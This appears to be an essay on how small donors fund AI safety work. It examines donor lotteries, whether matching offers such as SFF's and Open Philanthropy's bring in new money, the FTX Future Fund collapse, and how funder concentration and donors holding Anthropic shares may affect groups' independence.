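Telleen-Lawton entered a donor lottery with about $5,000 and won control of $46,000. He wrote in *Donor lottery debrief* that with the smaller sum he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among groups he already knew. With the larger sum, he looked for projects that would act differently because of his money. He gave half to a Czech group, which used it to hire its first full-time employee, by his estimate at least eight months sooner than it otherwise could have. He committed the other half to Epidemic Forecasting early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when established funders might have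 taken much longer to do so.

But he took more than three years to give all the money away, because well-known groups seemed to be getting what they needed from large funders. He thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling more people that he was looking for projects.

Other winners were slow too. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* reports that Rheingans-Yoo planned to give in three or four phases and had mostly settled the first phase about a year after the draw. Gleave (2018) published his reasoning in *2017 donor lottery report* ten months after winning and pointed other donors to several grantees that still had large funding gaps.

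In AI safety, a delay like this could lose more value than the research adds. With logarithmic returns, a winner who takes a year to improve their grants by 20% gains nothing if the field's funding grows by 20% in the meantime. At 2026's rate of growth, a year of research would have had to triple the value of the grants to make up for the delay. A winner can limit the loss by setting a deadline of a month or two.

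### Is a random winner good enough?

*Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025) objected that a lottery picks grantmakers by chance, whereas a fund picks them for their skill. The critic doubted that a random winner could beat an EA Funds manager after 40 hours of research and thought it more plausible that the winner would need 500. At $50 an hour, 500 hours would cost $25,000, so the winner of a $100,000 pot would have to make grants 25% better than the fund's just to justify the time.

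Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, replied that a lottery can help even if the winner does no extra research. If someone trades their donation for a 10% chance of directing ten times as much, and would give it in the same way as before, they do the same good on average for a tenth of the effort. The winner can also give everything to a fund if that looks best. This answers the objection for people who know their limits, but overconfident winners may still choose badly. A donor who would have given straight to a fund without any research saves no effort by entering.

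Choosing between funds can take serious work. In a comment on *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Buonanno wrote that with $500,000 to give, it made sense to ask knowledgeable people whether each fund was reliable. He concluded that one fund he might otherwise have donated to probably wasn't reliable at the time. AI safety donors now face a similar choice between the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund's regrantors.

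Buonanno also illustrates the critic's worry. Only after he won did he learn basic ideas such as "theory of change", an account of how a project is supposed to achieve its goal. He warned that winners might treat the pot as "monopoly money", and that one person with so much to give could fall prey to the unilateralist's curse.

A large budget doesn't always lead people to do more research. Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, wrote that he used to give enough each year to be in much the same position as a lottery winner. He didn't spend much time on research, and the research he did never changed his mind. Christiano replied that in the two cases he knew best, winning had led to very different grants. With so few cases, the 20% improvement in the worked example is still a guess.

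### What happens to everyone who loses

Kaufman objected mainly that donor lotteries are hard to explain. If a friend asks where a donor gave this year and the donor describes a gamble instead of naming a charity, the friend may think the donor was irresponsible. Losers also have less reason to keep learning about the field. Christiano suggested giving around 10% of one's donations directly, while Buonanno suggested about half for most people. Giving either share directly would keep donors practiced at choosing charities, but they would research those gifts only as much as any other small gift.

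A donor who enters a lottery each December with a 5% chance of winning has a 14% chance of winning at least once in three years and a 40% chance in ten. The long odds don't lower the average result, but a donor who expects the next three years to matter most for AI probably won't get to choose a grant in that time.

A losing donor's entry helps the guarantor, so it matters who the guarantor is. Shulman backed the January 2020 lotteries with money held for him at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A later commenter guessed that the money came from a $5 million Open Philanthropy grant. If so, losing entries added to a pool that the largest funder had paid for.

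### Does a larger pot solve the small donor's problems?

Winning $100,000 partly solves the access problem. The winner can ask a group's director for an hour without feeling guilty, and has enough to join Lightcone Commons if they are ready to give within months. But they have less than Longview and Coefficient look for in the donors they work with, so a single win gives them little access to private information about pending grants.

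A donor lottery doesn't prevent funging. If the winner gives the whole pot to a group Coefficient supports, Coefficient is more likely to notice $100,000 than $5,000 and reduce its next grant. The winner needs to ask about reserves, pending grants and refusals just as a small donor does, but the larger pot makes this worth the time. Telleen-Lawton came to think there was more room than he had expected for donors giving tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, though perhaps only for people well placed to hear about projects. He thought living and working among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area had helped him find projects. Since then, BlueDot, SFF's Speculators and the Transformative AI Fund have started making grants of the same size.

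A lottery is a poor choice for a donor whose favourite group is very small. Shulman's example is a group with a $50,000 budget, which would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. If returns are logarithmic, the gamble would do only about 60% as much good as the certain gift. For a group with a $1 million budget, it would do 96% as much. Winners can avoid most of this loss by spreading the pot over several groups, unless they care about only one.

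The same is true of someone who already knows a researcher who needs $5,000 and has no other likely funder. If they enter a lottery instead, there is a 95% chance they will have nothing to give the researcher.

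## Does donation matching bring in money that would not have been given?

If a funder promises to match donations to a group dollar for dollar, a donor can apparently turn $100 into $200. Whether the donor really adds the second $100 depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with it.

### Four kinds of matching offer

Suppose $100 does 10 units of good at the group that is raising money, and would do 6 units at the charity the matcher likes next best. Private spending counts as zero. For a 1:1 match, this is what a donor's $100 adds:

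| What the matcher does if the donor doesn't give | Extra money for the group | Extra good |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the group its $100 anyway | $100 | 10 units |
| Gives its $100 to the other charity | $200 | 14 units |
| Keeps its $100 for private use | $200 | 20 units |
| Pays a fixed pledge only if others reach a target | $100, plus the whole pledge if this gift decides the matter | 10 units, or far more |

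A match doubles the good a gift does only if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money. Suppose a donor gives a group $100, and the matcher adds $100 that would have gone to another charity. The group gets $200, but the other charity loses $100. If $100 would do 10 units of good at either one, the donor achieves no more than with an unmatched gift. If it would do 10 units at the group but 15 at the other charity, the donor achieves less.

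With a fixed pledge, the amount of matching money a gift brings in depends on how close the total is to the target. Suppose a foundation will pay $50,000 if others give $50,000, and their total is equally likely to end up anywhere between nothing and $100,000. A $100 gift then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the foundation pays, so it brings in $50 from the foundation on average. If a donor knows that others have already given $70,000, their gift brings in no extra money from the foundation.

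Most ordinary matches also have a cap. If other donors will reach it anyway, one more gift gets no more money out of the matcher:

*expected match = gift × matching rate × chance that some of the match would otherwise go unclaimed*

With a 1:1 match and a 40% chance of that, a $100 gift brings in $40.

### What the experiments found

Dean Karlan and John List published the best-known experiment on matching in 2007. They sent fundraising letters to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American nonprofit. A third got an ordinary letter. The rest got one saying that another donor would match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. The offer raised the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the amount raised per letter from 81 cents to 97 cents. The higher ratios worked no better than 1:1.

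About 84 cents of every dollar given under the match would have come in without it. The 3:1 match did not raise more than the 1:1 match, which suggests that donors were not responding to a bargain. The offer may have raised extra money by making the appeal feel more urgent, or by showing that someone else believed in the cause.

Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) tested whether a large gift has to be offered as a match to increase other donations. They wrote to about 25,000 people who had been to the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for a children's program. Those who gave after an ordinary letter gave €74 on average. When the letter said that a donor had already put up €60,000, the average was €132. When the opera offered to use the €60,000 for a 1:1 match, the average was €92. About 4% of people gave in each case. The opera would have done best to announce the large gift and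 leave out the match.

A match can also move donations from one year to another. Stephan Meier (2007) found that students at the University of Zurich gave more often to two university funds during a match. After it ended, they gave less often than students who had never had one. But Jonathan Meer (2017) studied DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for classroom supplies, and found no sign that matched requests took donations away from other requests on the site. He couldn't see what the donors gave elsewhere.

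None of these experiments involved AI safety. Donors who already worry that their gifts will displace a large funder's money may be more likely to ask where the matching money would have gone, and less likely to respond to a match if they don't like the answer.

### Are matching offers misleading?

GiveWell advised donors in 2011 to ignore most matching offers, because the matcher would usually have given the money anyway. Such an offer can do harm even if everyone means well. Suppose a donor's favorite group does 10 units of good with $100, while a second group does 7 and advertises a one-to-one match. The donor expects 14 units from the second group and switches. If the matcher would have given the money anyway, switching does 3 fewer units of good.

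Fundraisers say matching works. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* tells applicants that a match offers "a clear, immediate reason for supporters to donate" and sets a definite goal, and that an early deadline can create urgency.

MIRI's donation match expired on December 31, 2025. MIRI received $514,853 before December 25 and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. It credited donors who rallied to secure the match. But December 31 is also the last day American donors can make gifts that are tax-deductible for that year, so many of them might have given that week anyway.

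Even if a match raises more, that doesn't justify telling people they are doubling their impact when they aren't. The opera experiment suggests that a group may not need to make that claim. It can announce a large gift, say what more money would pay for, and give a real deadline for its decision.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges

Groups that apply to SFF can ask for part of their money as a match. They choose the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 of SFF money for each outside dollar. In 2025 SFF pledged $8.83 million to 29 groups in this way, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. These are some of the pledges the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed:

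| Group | Pledge | Match on a $100 gift | Outside donations needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $100 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $100 | $928,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $25 | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $696,000 | $25 | $2,784,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $300 | $90,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $26,000 | $100 | $26,000 |

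MIRI and Palisade advertised larger totals that include earlier fast grants from SFF. Palisade, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, said in *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) that SFF would double every donation up to $1,133,000, the full amount SFF recommended for the group in that round.

Once SFF has pledged one of these matches, the group gets only as much of the money as it can match with other donations, as MIRI told its donors. In an online discussion of MIRI's appeal, someone who works part time for SFF said that unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. Still, SFF might have given much of the money anyway. It describes these matches as another way to structure money from an ordinary grant, and the part-time worker guessed that SFF would have given MIRI less without the match, "but not a lot less".

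MIRI had therefore given up a fairly safe, perhaps slightly smaller grant for a larger sum that it might not get. A later donor could affect whether Tallinn paid. The value of that influence depends on what Tallinn would otherwise have done with the money. He gives a lot to AI safety and has no fixed budget for each round, so he might have given it to a similar group later. If his next $100 would do 9 units of good elsewhere and $100 to MIRI would do 10, a $100 gift that claims a 1:1 match is worth 2 × 10 − 9, or 11 units, compared with 10 without the match.

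The cap on matching also affects whether a gift brings in extra money. In early December, one reader projected from the pace of donations that MIRI would raise only $368,000 by the deadline, so a gift then looked very likely to bring in matching money. MIRI ended up raising about $202,000 more than it needed to claim the full match, so SFF would have paid the same amount if someone who gave $5,000 had kept it. Donors couldn't have known this at the time, since even MIRI's first count in January was only just over $1.6 million.

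SFF's rules make some of its matches easy to claim without any new giving. A donation counts even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the match, as long as the money arrives afterwards. It also counts if the donor is a foundation or has never heard of the match. A group like GovAI could therefore claim everything SFF had pledged to it with one large grant that was already on the way, and a small donor's $100 would then bring in nothing from SFF.

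The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't match money that comes directly or indirectly from the funders of the round. The program continued in 2026, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, and Dustin Moskovitz was one of that round's funders. Under the published rules, grants from his foundation, Good Ventures, should not count towards the 2026 matches. This makes it harder for groups to claim matches with money they already expected, so a small gift is more likely to matter.

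A match can have a minimum as well as a cap. SFF doesn't pay out less than $10,000 in matching funds per quarter. This hardly affects MIRI, but Modeling Cooperation, a small team that builds software for AI policy workshops, had to tell donors that it would get no matching funds unless it raised at least $10,000. A donor who gives $100 when the group has $9,900 releases $10,000. Suppose a donor thinks other gifts that quarter are equally likely to total anything up to $20,000. A $100 gift then has a 0.5% chance of releasing $10,000 and about a 50% chance of adding a normal $100 match. These are worth $50 each on average, so the gift brings in about $100, the same as it would with no minimum.

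A group can also lose its match because of the conditions attached. AI Safety Camp, a program that helps people start doing research, asked donors to email it a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them. SFF's pledges aren't legally binding, although SFF calls them a strong statement of intent.

### Open Philanthropy's match in 2023

In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped giving a guaranteed amount to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Instead, it offered to pay $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. EA Funds, which ran both, said the match was meant to help the funds stop relying on Open Philanthropy.

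Open Philanthropy tried to make sure it was matching new supporters. According to EA Funds, it wouldn't match donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds together, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. It had no similar rule to exclude a small donor who moved $1,000 from another AI safety group.

The Long-Term Future Fund had claimed its full match by December 21, more than a month before the deadline. If a donor had not given $100 in November, other people would very likely have claimed the $200 match by the deadline anyway, though the donor probably saw the gift as $300 for the fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million by then and didn't expect to reach its cap, so a $100 gift there could bring in $200 that the fund would not otherwise have received. According to the announcement that the first match was full, donors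 who liked both funds equally might prefer the Infrastructure Fund for this reason, as long as they thought it would use the money better than Open Philanthropy would.

The value of a matched gift depends on what the matcher would otherwise do with the money. This matters more with a 2:1 match, which takes twice as much from the matcher as a 1:1 match. If the fund does 10 units of good with $100 and Open Philanthropy would do 6 with the same amount, a $100 gift matched 2:1 is worth 3 × 10 − 2 × 6, or 18 units. If Open Philanthropy would do 12 units, the gift is worth only 6, less than the 10 it would be worth without a match.

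The unclaimed share of the second match is uncertain. Open Philanthropy later reported two grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513. If those were the matching payments and $3.5 million went to the Long-Term Future Fund, the other fund got about $1.5 million and Open Philanthropy kept about $2 million. But some of the $5 million was for running costs, so the unclaimed amount may have been larger.

### Matches from employers

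A match from an employer is more likely to be new money, because a company would often keep whatever its staff don't claim. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal for 2026, Google will match up to $10,000 of an employee's gifts to the charity. An employee who has used only part of their yearly allowance can double a $100 gift. If they always use the whole allowance, choosing Lightcone only moves the match from another charity.

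Some companies match donations from a fixed pot until it runs out. One donor estimated in 2021 that people in effective altruism were directing about $1 million a year from such offers by Facebook and the donation website Every.org. Most of that money would presumably have otherwise gone to charities other users chose. For someone who thinks AI safety is far more valuable than the average charity, nearly all of the match is still a gain.

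The largest match is Anthropic's three-for-one match of early employees' pledged shares. If the company would otherwise have kept the matching shares, an employee who pledged $100 worth ended up with $400 to give away, $300 of which charity would not otherwise have received. This is a strong reason to make the pledge, but little help in choosing where to give the money afterwards. Once Anthropic has matched the shares, giving the $400 to a research group brings in no extra money for charity, because the $400 would otherwise go to a different charity. People who don't work at Anthropic can't claim the match.

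### Tallinn's conditional offers

Tallinn pledged $10 million for Lightcone Commons on the condition that others gave a set amount. The other funders had tentatively promised more than that amount, so a small donor's gift would not have affected whether Tallinn's money was released.

Manifund reports that Tallinn has made a different offer for a prize that rewards AI companies for letting outsiders and rival labs inspect their security. He will give at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of "1:2" with other funders. The total prize is at most $20 million, so the rate must mean $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from others. Open Philanthropy's "2:1" meant $2 from the matcher for every $1 from donors. The order of the numbers isn't standard, so a donor who misreads it could misjudge the match by a factor of four.

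### Leverage and double counting

Matchers and donors each say that they attract the other's money. SFF tells applicants that a $100,000 match that brings in another $100,000 has more impact than an ordinary $100,000 grant. The donors who gave the other $100,000 may believe that they brought in SFF's money. If each side claims credit for the full $200,000, they claim $400,000 in total, although the applicant received only $200,000.

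If a donor and a foundation would each have given nothing without the other, both can correctly claim credit for all the money a group receives. But adding their claims together counts the same money twice, and each claim overstates the benefit if it ignores how the other side would otherwise have used its money. For example, a donor whose $50,000 gift persuades a foundation to give a group $1 million might say that every dollar unlocked $20. If the foundation would otherwise have given the $1 million to a group 90% as good, the gain from moving it is worth only $100,000, or $2 for every dollar the donor gave.

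SFF considers the outside donations a match would draw when it decides which groups to fund. Its algorithm first calculates what each group would get without a match. It then adds the value of the outside donations needed to claim the match to the value of SFF's money, and divides the total by the value of SFF's money alone to get a multiplier. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first $100,000 for a group is worth 100 units and the next $100,000 is worth 60. If SFF expects the group to claim all of a $100,000 match at 1:1, the multiplier is 160 ÷ 100, or 1.6. SFF then ranks the group as if each dollar did 60% more good.

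The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) multiplier is right only if the match causes all the outside donations. SFF allows for the possibility that a group won't claim the full match, but its outline mentions no discount for donations that would have come anyway. If all of them would have, the correct multiplier is 1. The method also rewards groups for offering donors a lower match rate. At 25 cents per dollar, a group has to raise $400,000 to claim $100,000, so the algorithm credits the match with attracting four times as much money as a 1:1 match would, even though donors have less reason to respond.

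To claim all $8.83 million of the 2025 pledges, the 29 groups would have needed about $15.4 million from others, or $1.75 for each dollar from SFF. If 16% of that would not have been given without the match, as in Karlan and List's experiment, the pledges would have brought in about $2.5 million extra, or 28 cents for each dollar from SFF. Donors to a political nonprofit in the 2000s are a poor model for AI safety donors, so the figure could be much higher or lower.

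Claims about follow-on funding have the same problem. Halcyon Futures helps start new AI safety organizations and reports that these organizations have raised $500 million in later funding. BlueDot counts more than $10 million raised by people who attended its startup program. Suppose a founder attends BlueDot's program, gets a first grant from Halcyon and then receives $2 million from Coefficient. All three can count the $2 million among their results, so adding up their reports would give $6 million.

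### What to ask about a match

Someone who can't get clear answers to these questions should decide as if there were no match:

- If donors don't claim all the money, who keeps it, and what will they do with it?
- Has this matcher ever held money back when a group fell short?
- How much of the match is left, and how much do you expect to raise before the deadline?
- Are you expecting any large gifts or grants that would count towards it?
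- How much will the matcher add to my $100, in dollars, and is there a minimum you have to reach first?
- By what date must my money arrive, and do you need a receipt from me?
- If you say that each dollar unlocks several more, who else is counting the same money, and where would it have gone otherwise?

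## Does having many funders make an organization more independent?

A gift that brings in no matching money may still make a group less dependent on its main funder. The group is then more likely to survive if that funder stops giving. Its staff may feel freer to publish conclusions the funder won't like, and outsiders may have more reason to believe what they publish.

A group can get one of these benefits without the others. If ten shareholders of an AI company each pay a tenth of the group's budget, the group can survive losing any one of them. But its research on that company may be no freer or more credible than if one shareholder paid for everything.

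### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In November 2022, AI safety groups suddenly lost a funder, the FTX Future Fund. FTX, a crypto exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the fund that February. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million, according to its own update. Its staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), the staff said they expected the fund to break its promises to many grantees.

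Sixty of the 76 AI grants had come through a regranting program in which more than 100 people had their own budgets. These people had different contacts and opinions, but one company funded all their budgets. Regranting can make the choice of grants more varied without making the field's income more secure.

Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, had received a $1.25 million grant from FTX. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says returning it was an easy decision because ARC hadn't spent most of it and had other supporters who would fill the gap. The charities behind 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, known together as Effective Ventures, paid back $26.8 million, the amount they had received from FTX in 2022,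 according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*. Some of that money came from other donors, who agreed to let the charities use it for the settlement.

Lightcone had a much harder time after FTX collapsed. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that the organization returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of the original amount on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and the company that runs SFF's grant rounds provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld money added up to $1.29 million. So FTX's collapse also reduced Lightcone's income from a funder that had stayed.

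Lightcone had three large funders in 2022, but this did not keep its funding secure. FTX failed, Good Ventures left in 2024, and part of SFF's grants went to repaying an advance. Lightcone estimated very roughly that it had a sixth of its 2022 funding left. It had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, and individuals had helped it survive 2023. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Gifts this large are weak evidence that $500 donors can rescue a group. Buterin and McCaleb had also made their fortunes in crypto, the same industry as FTX, so a worse crash could have stopped their gifts too.

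A second funder offers less protection when other grantees turn to it at the same time. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money or wanted to return it. It gave individuals $753,162 for career transitions and the University of Maryland $350,000 for research on how neural networks generalize. But in answers to questions about the collapse, Open Philanthropy had warned that if FTX's grants stopped, more groups would compete for its own money and it would have to raise its funding bar. Groups that had never taken FTX money could therefore lose funding too.

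### Fewer disasters, more small losses

Suppose a group's only funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If the group gets half its money from each of two such funders, who decide independently, the chance that it loses everything falls to 1%, but the chance that it loses at least half rises to 19%. Having two funders is therefore safer for a group that can survive on half its budget, but riskier for one that would have to close. If the second funder always copies the first, the chance of losing everything is 10% again.

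Other donors may also make the largest funder less likely to leave. In Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2024 exits, Alexander Berger argued that being a disproportionately large funder took up Good Ventures' time and energy, and that more funders would reduce this burden. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening". Another participant thought that treating two large funders as enough was a mistake even before anyone knew FTX would fail.

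### Influence without orders

A funder can influence a group's conclusions without asking for a change. A director who gets 80% of the budget from one foundation might guess that a report would annoy the foundation and decide to study something else. The foundation may never know, and might have welcomed the report.

Funding can also change a field even if nobody censors themselves. Suppose ten AI policy groups have equal budgets, and only five want strict legal limits on AI companies. If donors increase those five groups' budgets by 10% a year and the other five's by 50%, the other five will have 72% of the money after three years. Lawmakers will then hear much more from the groups that don't want strict limits, even though nobody has changed their mind.

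The best evidence on funding and research comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors may have gained an advantage in ways these checks can miss, such as comparing their product with a weak treatment or leaving bad results unpublished.

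These figures are most relevant to groups that test an AI company's models with the company's money. A foundation usually has no product being tested, so we have no reason to expect an effect of the same size. Two other findings may apply better to foundations. Alice Fabbri and colleagues concluded in a 2018 review that companies tend to steer research towards questions with commercial value, and a foundation can likewise choose which questions researchers study. In 2021 Sam McCrabb and colleagues surveyed 104 researchers who had run public health trials. Eighteen percent reported at least one of seven kinds of pressure to suppress findings, most commonly a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavorable. Many such trials depend on governments and charities, so the problem isn't limited to companies selling something.

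### What has happened in AI safety?

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of Coefficient ordering an AI safety group to change a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because self-censorship leaves no record. Some evidence comes from the 2024 discussion, in which Oliver Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt about Good Ventures' restrictions. Based on this account, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

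Journalists have paid more attention to Coefficient's influence on policy. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also feared that the rules it favored would help leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy. That December, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

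These reports suggest that one funder paid for many of the people advising the government, but they don't show that anyone changed their advice to please it. The fellows may have worried about catastrophic risks long before they applied, in which case the funding affected who advised the government more than what those advisers thought.

Some grantees publish criticism of their funders. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient, reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The same article quoted a philosopher who doubts that Coefficient is as well informed as it believes. Elmore's accusation is hard to test, since Coefficient could have had other reasons to turn her group down. But the article shows that a publication can depend heavily on Coefficient and still report what Coefficient's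 critics say.

### Will outsiders trust the results?

Funding can damage a group's credibility even if it has no effect on the work. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. When the summary named a drug company as the funder instead of the US National Institutes of Health, the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug fell by about half. The doctors trusted company-funded trials less even when the methods were rigorous.

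Small donors can do little to make a group look independent if one large funder remains. A journalist who learns that Coefficient pays for 70% of a think tank's work will probably write much the same story as if it paid for 95%. Small donations are more useful if they let the group refuse money that would make people doubt its work. For example, an evaluator that needs $50,000 to test a company's models could raise the money from individuals and tell the public that the company had paid nothing.

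### Donors who own Anthropic shares

The new wealth at Anthropic makes this problem harder, because many of the likely donors work for a company that AI safety groups are supposed to watch. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Transformer reports that the policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review AI companies' safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the revision, wrote that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might do such reviews.

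A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donors who do. If the reviewer persuaded a government to slow Anthropic down, the share price might fall and those donors would have less to give. Even a reviewer that has never met these donors has this problem if it expects their money.

Critics expect donors who work at Anthropic to favor work the company finds acceptable, such as model testing and technical research, over campaigns for a halt to AI development. This could happen without coordination, because the donors share an employer and many share friends, sources of information and advisers. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

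Thousands of employees probably don't all think alike, and some may want to fund the company's critics, but a modest shared preference would be enough to skew the field if most of the new money came from one company. Even so, in the example of the ten policy groups, the donors increased every group's budget.

Some people with a stake in Anthropic already fund its opponents. Moskovitz invested in the company early and gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants an international halt to the race Anthropic is in. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. So owning shares doesn't prevent a donor from supporting strict limits. But both men worried about AI risk before Anthropic existed, and neither works alongside its staff.

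It is too early to tell whether employees will behave the same way, because most of them can't sell their shares until 2027. A useful test would compare how fast funding grows for groups that call for binding limits and for groups with similar records that don't. But slower growth could mean donors honestly thought the campaigns were less effective.

### Safeguards

Organizations have responded in very different ways. The table combines policies that Transformer described in March 2026 with more recent information from Manifund.

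| Organization | Policy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation | Takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy | Outside investors in AI companies may still be able to give |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer | Takes no money from companies building frontier AI or from their employees | It takes grants from Longview, whose donors could include such employees |
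| METR | Takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | The written rule may allow gifts from other employees, though METR says it is stricter in practice |
| Coefficient Giving | By default, donates its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation | It covers investments by Coefficient and Good Ventures, not everything their funders own |
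| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies | Readers have to judge whether the money affects its work |

The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of AI companies when Transformer checked.

Refusing money from AI company staff is the clearest safeguard, but it works only if a group can trace the money's source. An employee's gift could arrive through a donor-advised fund or an adviser that pools donations. Refusal can also make a group more dependent on its remaining funders. If a group turns down $500,000 from AI company staff and Coefficient replaces it, the group depends less on the industry but more on its largest funder. Small donors with no ties to AI companies could help with both problems.

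Coefficient may keep a small financial interest in those companies even after giving its shares away. It already gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation, so if the donated shares rise in value, it could later give the charity less cash. This funging would leave Coefficient with more to spend elsewhere. According to Manifund, Coefficient plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by late 2027, so the shares could matter to both organizations. But this indirect interest is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares, and the investments are a small part of what Coefficient oversees.

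### The public support test

Small gifts can also help an American charity accept a large one without becoming a private foundation. To avoid that status, many charities need to get at least a third of their support from the public, measured over five years. Gifts from one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over that period. Money from governments and other publicly supported charities normally counts in full.

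Suppose small donors give a charity $1 million over five years, none of them reaches the 2% limit, and one private foundation gives the rest. If *S* is the total from small donors, the most the charity can accept from the foundation is:

*largest grant = S × (1 − 0.3133) / 0.3133, or about 2.19 × S*

The 0.3133 is one third minus the 2% of total support that the foundation can supply as public support. In this example, the limit on the foundation's giving is about $2.19 million, which brings total support to $3.19 million. Of that, $1 million from small donors and about $64,000 from the foundation count as public, which is one third of the total. Another $10,000 from small donors would raise the foundation's limit by about $21,900.

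The extra room matters only if the foundation wants to give more and the charity is close to the limit, which many charities aren't. A new charity doesn't have to pass the test in its first five years. An older one that falls below a third can still qualify with 10% public support if it can show, among other things, that it is actively seeking more. At 10%, the same $1 million from small donors would allow a grant of $11.5 million. Grants from donor-advised funds have also usually counted in full as public support, because a public charity makes them, although in 2017 the IRS proposed attributing them to the original donor.

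A charity that fails the public support test for long enough becomes a private foundation. It then faces much stricter limits on lobbying, and other foundations have to supervise how it spends their grants. Donors can find a charity's public support percentage in Schedule A of its publicly available tax return. A charity at 60% passes easily, so helping it pass the test is not a reason to give.

### What 5% or 30% of a budget buys

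Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, has $500,000 in reserve, and gets its money from one main funder and some small donors. If the main funder leaves but the small donors keep giving, the group can continue as before or cut its spending in half.

| Small donors' share of the original budget | Time until the money runs out at full spending | Time at half spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 12 months |
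| 5%, or $50,000 a year | 6.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 30%, or $300,000 a year | 8.6 months | 30 months |

If small donors provide 5% of a group's budget, they extend the time it can operate after losing its main funder by about ten days at full spending. At 30%, they add a year and a half if the group is willing to shrink, which is long enough to apply to most other funders. A director with that much time can also risk publishing something the main funder will dislike. The reserve matters even more, because without it a group that gets 30% of its budget from small donors would immediately have to cut 70% of its spending.

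A hundred people giving $500 each could supply the 5%. The group would need 600 such donors, or 60 giving $5,000 each, to supply the 30%. Finding and keeping them takes staff time, and some groups couldn't survive on 30% anyway. Lightcone Infrastructure wanted about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. If small donors had provided 30% of the $2 million and all other funders had left, Lightcone would have had $600,000, less than half of what it needed to stay open.

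The number of donors can make a group look more independent than it is. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. A group with one funder at 95% and many tiny donors has the equivalent of about 1.1 funders. If the large funder's share falls to 70%, the figure rises to about 2.0. At that share, if the small donors all follow the same adviser and would leave together, they count as one funder, and the figure is only about 1.7.

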